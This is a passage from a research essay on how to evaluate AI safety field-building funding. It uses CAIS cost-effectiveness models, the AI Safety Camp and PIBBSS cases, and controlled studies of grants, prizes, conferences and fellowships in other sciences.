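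A judgement about the value of a topic can also outweigh everything else in the model. The modellers considered a hypothetical prize with $15,000 less in prize money, on a topic they rated as ten times more relevant than trojans. They estimated its cost-effectiveness at 9,900 QARYs per $1 million, about 25 times that of the real prize. Two funders who disagree about whether proofs about debate will ever help make AI safe could therefore use the same model and reach opposite conclusions about funding theorists.

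CAIS published the code, so outsiders could check it. One reader calculated that the party's estimated benefit was about half a research year per guest, which he found surprisingly high. He also noticed that the code seemed to divide by 400 guests, although average attendance in the model was about 312. In the discussion of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which covers CAIS's student programmes, another reader asked where a tenfold difference in ability came from, because every ability setting he could find in the code was 1.

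The models may be more useful for comparing versions of the same programme. Cutting $75,000 of award money from the workshop would lower its estimated benefit from 360 to 250 QARYs but roughly double the estimated benefit per dollar. CAIS meant the models to support its decisions without determining them, which seems sensible given how many of the inputs are guesses.

### What one assumption does to a published estimate

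AI Safety Camp puts people interested in the field into teams that work on a research project with a mentor. Its organisers commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Arb Research, which estimated that 5–10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. Arb surveyed participants and also looked up 101 people from three past camps. It identified those who had done more safety research after the camp and judged whether they would have succeeded without it.

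Arb Research checked what participants had actually done, which is better than relying on their own accounts. But it had no comparison group, so what they would have done without the camp was still a matter of opinion. Arb disclosed that both of its directors had attended the camp, though Sam Holton, who did the investigation, worked independently. Arb invited the directors and the camp's organisers to comment on the report before publication.

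AI Safety Camp then used a preliminary result in a funding appeal, claiming one new researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000. In the same appeal, the camp warned that it would probably close without more money. In a forum discussion of the camp's funding, one of the organisers accepted that the conflicts of interest were a reason to be somewhat sceptical of the report.

To compare the camp with CAIS's programmes, Holton assumed that each new researcher contributes ten QARYs. At $30,000 per researcher, that is 333 QARYs per $1 million. The next table shows how both estimates change if some of the people Arb counted as new would have entered the field anyway.

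| Share wrongly counted as new | Cost per new researcher | QARYs per $1 million (at the higher cost) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $12,000–30,000 | 333 |
| 25% | $16,000–40,000 | 250 |
| 50% | $24,000–60,000 | 167 |
| 75% | $48,000–120,000 | 83 |
| 90% | $120,000–300,000 | 33 |

On CAIS's figures, the camp is no more cost-effective than paying a scientist for a year if half of these researchers would have entered the field anyway, and about as cost-effective as supporting a doctoral student if 90% would have. In a group of 101 people, 5–10% is only five to ten researchers, so misjudging three to five of them would be enough to double the cost per researcher.

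The ten-year figure affects the estimate just as much. Holton described it as already discounted for time, and CAIS discounts research by 20% a year. At that rate, even an endless career adds up to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 years. To reach ten, a recruit's work would have to be at least twice as valuable per year as CAIS's standard research year. Using five years instead of ten lowers the camp's estimate to 167, even with the counterfactual assumption unchanged.

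Holton thought his result was similar to CAIS's estimate for MLSS, one of its student programmes. But a summary table accompanying the models lists MLSS at only 19 QARYs per $1 million. The closest figure to 333 in that table is 340, for a scheme of undergraduate stipends.

### Why Ryan Kidd funded PIBBSS

Individual grantmakers often have to decide without any evaluation. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd (2024) explains his $25,000 grant to the fellowship through Manifund, a platform where grantmakers decide independently and in public. He thought PIBBSS supported speculative basic research that other institutions neglected and that might prove critical if alignment turned out to be harder than he expected.

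He also thought PIBBSS could train what he calls Connectors, people who bridge theory and experiment and sometimes start new lines of research. In his view, they need 12 to 24 months to develop, and few employers are looking for them. Counting how many fellows quickly find jobs would therefore undervalue a programme that produced Connectors.

As evidence of PIBBSS's record, Kidd named Adam Shai's work on computational mechanics, Gabriel Weil's on liability law and Martín Soto's on decision theory. These three good examples are relevant evidence for a funder who thinks a few exceptional people do most of the good, but they don't give a success rate. That funder would still need to know whether the three would have done similar work without PIBBSS, which Kidd doesn't discuss.

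Kidd acknowledged that he hadn't examined how PIBBSS chose its fellows, and that he thought his money would make little difference because PIBBSS already had a large budget. He also said that he didn't really know how to evaluate speculative basic research and would rather defer to experts, and that PIBBSS seemed well placed to provide that expertise. In practice, PIBBSS would be judging the research that his grant paid for.

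His main worry about the research was that PIBBSS might move towards mainstream interpretability. Nora Ammann, a co-founder who was still on its board, replied that she hadn't been entirely happy with the research from its first two years. She had seen many promising theoretical ideas come to nothing because nobody tested them against real systems. PIBBSS had responded by admitting some experimental researchers, and she favoured keeping them at roughly 10–15% of a cohort. This is one of the few clear cases of a programme changing because of its results, and the change was based on the judgement of the person running it.

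A mentor who worked on interpretability argued for 10–20%, because theorists and experimenters learn from each other. That year's fellowship lead agreed with Kidd that PIBBSS should seek more feedback on how it selected people, and said it didn't currently do this very well. Most of the people who replied at length had worked for PIBBSS or mentored its fellows, so the thread was useful for inside knowledge but didn't replace an independent review.

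A commenter from outside this group questioned whether the research would matter even if it succeeded. He expected AI companies to rely on easier methods that work only if AI improves gradually, and to ignore theory designed for a sudden jump. Kidd answered that the speed of improvement mattered less to him than how much time was left. He thought theory about idealised agents would be most useful if progress stalled for long enough to design reliable systems, or if people asked AI systems to solve alignment and needed a way to check their answers. Counting publications or students cannot settle this disagreement, because those counts don't measure whether the research is worth doing.

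### Who can afford to check

A programme that reports to the people who renew its funding has an incentive to choose flattering measures. It can do this without saying anything false, for example by giving a retention rate without the response rate. Grantmakers have a similar incentive, since poor results reflect badly on whoever recommended the grant. It would help if funders chose and paid the evaluator, and agreed before seeing any results which outcome they would use and publish.

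Funders keep some of their evaluations private, which makes the published record look better than it should. Sempere kept most of his grant-by-grant judgements private because a wrong or harsh one could hurt somebody who had taken a reasonable risk. Open Philanthropy published only the top ten scores on each of its measures, partly because it feared that readers would think worse of low-scoring organisations than the evidence justified. PIBBSS seems to give its full report only to funders, and the promised lessons from the AI Alignment Prize don't appear to have been published. Funders have good reasons to keep individual judgements private, but they could still publish totals that include the failures.

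Small funders can fairly say that they can't afford controlled studies. Open Philanthropy's payments to survey respondents alone would have come to $43,400 if everyone had accepted, which is more than Kidd's whole grant. Small funders also offer speed. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, Manifund can make grants within days, and an eighteen-month follow-up of rejected applicants would not help with those decisions. But a small funder can still keep cheap records, such as what applicants would do without the money and whom it turned down, and several funders could pool these records with the applicants' consent.

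The largest funders can't use this excuse. Coefficient Giving's team could pay for a careful study of past grants with $150,000, or 0.1% of what it gave away in 2025.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, made a round of grants in 2015 that would suit such a study. *AI grant results* (FLI, 2015) reports about 300 applications requesting about $100 million in total, from which FLI invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) announced 37 winning teams, who were to share about $7 million over three years. Their subjects included economics and law as well as computer science, so some may have been theorists.

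Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 because it thought there were more good proposals than the Future of Life Institute (FLI) could otherwise fund. It followed up in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), which FLI staff reviewed before publication. Most projects had started by September 2015, so the update came less than two years into three-year grants, too early to show what recipients did after their funding ended.

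An evaluator could now look at about eight years of work done since the grants were due to end. If FLI invited about 75 teams and funded 37, about 38 narrowly missed out. Comparing the two groups could reliably detect a difference of about 32 percentage points, on the assumptions used above for the Alignment Project. FLI would have to supply the names of the unfunded teams and ask if they would take part.

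## What controlled studies in other sciences show

Economists and programme evaluators have tracked scientists who received a grant, won a prize, attended a meeting or held a fellowship, and compared them with similar scientists who didn't. Most of this work concerns biomedicine, so the estimates don't apply directly to theorists entering alignment, but they suggest which effects last and how long an evaluator has to wait to see them.

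### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes sets aside $2–3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as childhood brain tumours, and invites proposals. According to Kyle Myers's online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, NIH staff use these calls to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants. AISI chose the Alignment Project's research areas for a similar reason.

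NIH's procedure let Myers, an economist at Harvard, separate the effect of the money from the quality of the proposals. A panel scores each proposal on its science, but the proposal then competes for the budget of an institute devoted to a disease. Two equally good proposals can have different chances of being funded because one institute has more money to spend.

*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) reports that winners of targeted grants published more than unsuccessful applicants with proposals of equal quality, and that their papers were closer to the topic of the call for proposals. Both differences faded after four to five years. NIH's standard grants last three to five years, so the differences seem to have lasted about as long as the funding. This study is the closest to a direct test of whether targeted grants produce sustained research, and its result is discouraging.

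Myers's study doesn't settle the question for alignment, because it covered the scientists who applied but not their students, who may be the ones who stay. Losing applicants could also revise their proposals and enter NIH's ordinary competition. If some of them began working on the topic that way, the gap between them and the winners would have closed even though the winners hadn't left.

Myers also estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change what they research, based on who applied to each call, how much was on offer and how similar the topic was to each scientist's earlier work. Scientists would have to expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30%, a shift that is common in his data. The Alignment Project's largest usual award, £1 million, is about a third of that.

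Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an earlier version of the estimate, in which moving by one standard deviation costs four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers calls a move of that size qualitatively small. His example for economists starts from a paper on scale in drug discovery and gives three possible next projects, spaced one standard deviation apart: the advantages of size in drug research, experience and alliances in drug development, and the effect of Medicare on drug companies' research. All three are still about the pharmaceutical industry, so an economist moving from there to incentives for AI agents would go much further.

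The fourfold figure is for expected funding, which is the size of the award multiplied by the chance of getting it. A funder could raise the chance instead of the award. The Alignment Project funded 60 of more than 800 applications (about 7.5%). If it privately invited a small group of theorists and funded 30% of them, each could expect four times as much funding from an award of the same size. Invitations would also let the funder choose theorists whose work is further from alignment, whereas an open call mostly attracts those whose work is already close to it.

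*Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) describes Myers's finding that scientists' decisions to apply to NIH calls depended strongly on how similar the call was to their past work. Being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Offering more money also attracted more applicants, but it mattered far less. If alignment calls work the same way, many of their applicants will already have been working on something very similar.

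Moving scientists to a new topic is expensive partly because of equipment, since a single piece of laboratory apparatus often costs more than $100,000. Theorists don't need this equipment, so they should be cheaper to move. But specialised knowledge and a preference for familiar problems also raise the cost, and theorists have both. Myers's $4 million estimate combines all these factors, so it doesn't show how much less it would cost to move a mathematician.

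His measure of distance may also work poorly for theorists. It compares the topics of two documents and treats them as closer when both draw heavily on the same rare topics. A complexity theorist's first paper on debate might use a technique she has relied on for years but describe it in unfamiliar vocabulary. The measure would then exaggerate how far she had moved, as it would for a relabelled paper.

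Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, concludes, however, that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, and that this may more than offset the extra cost. In the 2018 version, he judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about equal. Both conclusions are about the research NIH gets for its money. A funder who mainly wants people to stay in alignment should give more weight to the fading.

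Myers was surprised that he knew of no grant meant just to let scientists change their focus. Funders nearly always expect the money to produce research. The Alignment Project has the same gap, because it doesn't pay for training. A grant that funded a year of reading and conversation for a probability theorist, with no paper due at the end, would pay directly for the part of changing focus that Myers found expensive.

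### Long funding and the freedom to leave

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American research charity, funds people instead of projects. It appoints most investigators for five years and usually renews them at least once. Those it drops get two more years of funding while they look for other support. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared HHMI investigators with similarly accomplished scientists who depended on NIH grants, which are shorter and harder to renew after a failure.

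The details are in their working paper, first issued in 2009. It covers 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995. HHMI's runners-up weren't available for comparison, so the economists used 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled HHMI's choices. If p is the estimated chance that HHMI would appoint someone with a given record, that person counts in proportion to p/(1 − p). A prizewinner with a 50% chance therefore counts four times as much as one with a 20% chance. The effect is then

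effect = average change among HHMI investigators − weighted average change among prizewinners

where each change runs from before the appointment to after it.

By this method, HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output by 39% and nearly doubled the number of their papers among the most cited 1%. The investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. This makes it harder to argue that HHMI merely picked people who were about to succeed, since such people shouldn't also fail more often. The investigators also changed subjects more than the prizewinners did, with about 10% less overlap between the keywords of their earlier and later papers.

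For three years the two groups published at much the same rate, and HHMI's investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. Azoulay and his colleagues asked eight current and former investigators about this. Some had been eager to begin new projects, for example on a different disease or in a different discipline, while others had waited until HHMI renewed them to branch out. A theorist on one of AISI's grants of six to 24 months would run out of money before the point at which HHMI's investigators pulled ahead.

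An evaluator's ranking could therefore depend on when they check the results. Myers's targeted grants had an early effect that disappeared after four to five years, about when HHMI's investigators began to pull ahead. The two studies measure somewhat different things, but a funder who checked after three years would probably prefer the targeted grants, and might prefer HHMI's approach after eight.

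HHMI also gave its investigators much more money, and per dollar they published no more than scientists with NIH grants. The selection committee may also have chosen people who were already about to try something new. Azoulay and colleagues think this unlikely, because the investigators' and prizewinners' earlier work was similar in the novelty of its topics and the range of journals that cited it, and because much the same kind of people select both groups. But they can't rule it out, and they can't fully separate the effect of patience from that of a larger budget.

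The 73 HHMI investigators trained 83 people who later won early-career prizes, an average of 1.1 per investigator, compared with 0.2 in the control group. This comparison uses raw counts, and the strongest students probably sought out HHMI laboratories, but it is one of the few in this literature that measures students' outcomes.

HHMI lets its investigators follow their own interests, which is a drawback for anyone trying to recruit for a particular field. A mathematician with ten years of unrestricted money could take up alignment and then drop it for something else. Long funding is most promising for a theorist who already wants to work on alignment but doesn't have the money to get through the slow years at the start. It might also hurt recipients professionally. NIH's reviewers scored HHMI investigators' applications more harshly than the control group's, although the investigators may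 have put less effort into their applications.

### What prizes do to winners and to everyone else

In *Prizes and Productivity* (2015), George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, with contenders of similar ability who didn't win. The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the award. Afterwards the medallists published less, partly because they began to study unfamiliar topics.

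Jacob Tsimerman's decision to found an institute for AI safety fits this pattern, though one case can't show that a medal caused it. A $5,000 award in an essay contest doesn't give mathematicians the reputation that lets medalists take risks, so this finding has little bearing on contests like ARC's. It is more useful for predicting what happens when a distinguished mathematician changes subject. Their publications may fall for several years, and anyone counting papers could mistake a serious move into alignment for a loss of interest.

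Prizes may do more to recruit other researchers to a topic than to recruit the winners. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Ching Jin, Yifang Ma and Brian Uzzi, 2021) covers more than 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines and matches topics whose researchers had won a prize with similar topics whose researchers hadn't. Over the following five to ten years, the prizewinning topics attracted 37% more new entrants, kept 55% more of their scientists and produced 40% more papers than the matched topics.

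Prize committees may be good at spotting topics that are about to grow, and matching on past growth can't fully correct for this. The prizes also rewarded finished work by people in established disciplines, whereas ARC offered money for answers it didn't yet have. Topics grew more when the prize belonged to a particular discipline, rewarded recent work or came with money. This suggests an annual award from an established society of theoretical computer scientists for the best recent theorem on overseeing AI systems, which no alignment contest has tried so far. The award would mainly be aimed at the winner's colleagues and students. An evaluator would have to count newcomers to the topic, since the winner would already be working on it.

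### Meetings and new co-authors

The best evidence on workshops comes from an experiment at Harvard Medical School. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (2017), Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned researchers interested in a grant competition to 90-minute sessions where they shared information about their work. Two researchers assigned to the same session were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together than two who weren't, even though they all worked for the same institution, in the same area.

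In 2012, Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting after it had settled the programme. A second study, *Lost in the Storm* (Raquel Campos, Fernanda Leon and Ben McQuillin, 2018), estimated that the cancellation made participants 16% less likely to write a paper with somebody else on the programme. Everybody in the study had planned to go, which avoids the usual objection that people who attend conferences are the ones who want to collaborate.

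Both results support the claim that meetings create collaborations, but the people who met already worked in the same subject. A complexity theorist and an engineer on a safety team have less in common, and Myers's findings on similarity suggest they would be slower to start collaborating. They are also less likely to have met elsewhere, so an introduction could help them more. These studies can't show which effect is stronger. Applying for a grant together is also a much smaller commitment than still working on alignment a year later.

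Boudreau's design would be easy to copy, because it assigns people to rooms and turns nobody away. Suppose ILIAD divided 150 attendees at random among five rooms for one afternoon. Then 2,175 pairs of people would share a room and 9,000 wouldn't. If two in every thousand pairs would write a paper together anyway, that would be about four of the pairs who shared a room. A 75% increase would make it seven or eight. One conference would be too few to distinguish that increase from luck, but four or five combined might be enough. The organisers would need to keep the room lists and look up joint papers later.

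This would measure how much an introduction helps people who had already decided to come. The travel-money lottery suggested earlier would better test whether the conference itself brings anyone into alignment research.

### Fellows who stayed, and the jobs that kept them

The US National Cancer Institute has run its Cancer Prevention Fellowship since 1987. It is a useful model for alignment because it takes people from other disciplines, including laboratory biology and the social sciences, and tries to turn them into specialists in a new field. Fellows get up to four years of support, a mentor and, if they need one, a master's degree in public health.

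In the survey that Faupel-Badger and colleagues ran in 2014, 62 of 119 alumni (52.1%) spent most of their working time on cancer prevention, compared with 13 of 85 applicants (15.3%) whom the institute had interviewed and turned down. The odds of doing so were about 6 times as high for alumni. Adjusting for differences such as age, degree and discipline lowered this odds ratio to 4.99, with a 95% interval from 1.91 to 13.0. From a baseline of 15.3%, the adjusted ratio corresponds to about 47%, and the interval runs from about 26%, which would still be a respectable effect, to about 70%.

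The comparison is strict because every rejected applicant in it had completed a postdoc elsewhere. It therefore tested whether this fellowship kept people in cancer prevention better than ordinary postdoctoral training did.

Some selection remains, because the interviewers met both groups and preferred one. They may well have chosen the candidates who seemed most committed to prevention, and the adjustment doesn't account for interview scores or earlier interest. The groups also differed in ways that are hard to correct for fully. For example, more than half of the rejected applicants were 50 or older, compared with 31% of the alumni. Everyone reported their own working time, and Faupel-Badger and colleagues note that alumni may define cancer prevention more broadly because the programme taught them to.

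Controlling for the type of employer could have hidden part of the fellowship's effect, because the fellowship may have helped alumni get jobs at NIH, which includes the NCI. About 40% of alumni worked there, compared with 11% of the rejected applicants.

The institute repeated the survey in 2024, and *Outcomes of the NCI cancer prevention fellowship program* reports a less impressive result. The "any time" rows below include people who spent most of their time on prevention.

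| Survey and time spent on cancer prevention | Alumni | Applicants who didn't take part | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, most of their time | 52.1% | 15.3% | 37 points |
| 2024, most of their time | 49.2% | 30.6% | 19 points |
| 2014, any time | 88.2% | 55.3% | 33 points |
| 2024, any time | 87.9% | 59.2% | 29 points |

Between 2014 and 2024, the gap between alumni and applicants halved on the stricter measure, almost entirely because the applicants did better, but hardly changed on the looser one. The most likely explanation is that the applicants who replied in 2024 were unrepresentative. The survey reached 320 applicants and 52 replied (16%), compared with 189 of 261 alumni (72%). Applicants whom the institute had turned down years earlier had little reason to reply unless their careers had gone well or they still cared about the subject. Chance may also have contributed, since the rough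 95% intervals for the gap overlap, running from 25 to 49 points in 2014 and from 4 to 33 in 2024.

In the later survey, among people working in epidemiology or public health, alumni were no more likely than applicants to be in cancer prevention. Among everyone else, the odds were six times as high for alumni, with an interval from 1.2 to 30. Epidemiologists can move into prevention without much help, while a laboratory biologist may need the fellowship. If the same holds in alignment, a fellowship would do more for a theorist such as a geometer than for a machine learning student who already reads the Alignment Forum. But the evidence is thin. It rests on 37 applicants, and some alumni may count as epidemiologists only because the fellowship trained them.

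Alumni satisfaction ratings would not have shown any of this. In 2024, 98% of respondents said they would do the fellowship again, and at least 70% rated it very or extremely beneficial for their knowledge and skills. Fewer rated it that highly for its effect on the direction of their research, which is what a recruiter most wants to change.

The NCI's four-year fellowship, which includes a degree, is a much larger intervention than three months at PIBBSS, and it prepares people for a field with many employers. In the 2014 survey, people who worked for a university or the government had about seven times the odds of spending most of their time on cancer prevention, compared with those in other jobs. Part of this difference arises because people who want to do prevention look for jobs where they can. Still, fellows leaving the NCI can apply to cancer centres, public health schools and government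 agencies across the United States, while theorists leaving an alignment fellowship can apply only to a few safety teams and to mathematics or computer science departments willing to hire someone to work on alignment.

The reasons people gave for leaving cancer prevention suggest that a lack of jobs was only part of the explanation. In 2014, 22 of the 38 rejected applicants who had left said their interests had changed, compared with two of the 14 alumni who had left. Roughly a quarter of each group said they couldn't find a suitable job. The fellowship may have worked partly by keeping people interested in the subject for longer, which an alignment fellowship could also do. Retaining them would be harder if jobs were scarcer than in cancer prevention, as they probably are for theorists without tenure.

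Alignment programmes could use the survey's main question now. The NCI asked people what percentage of their current work was in cancer prevention and gave them five ranges to choose from. This format would record the part-time involvement of a mathematician who spends a fifth of her time on debate protocols, whereas a yes-or-no question about working on AI safety would count her as fully in the field or fully outside it.
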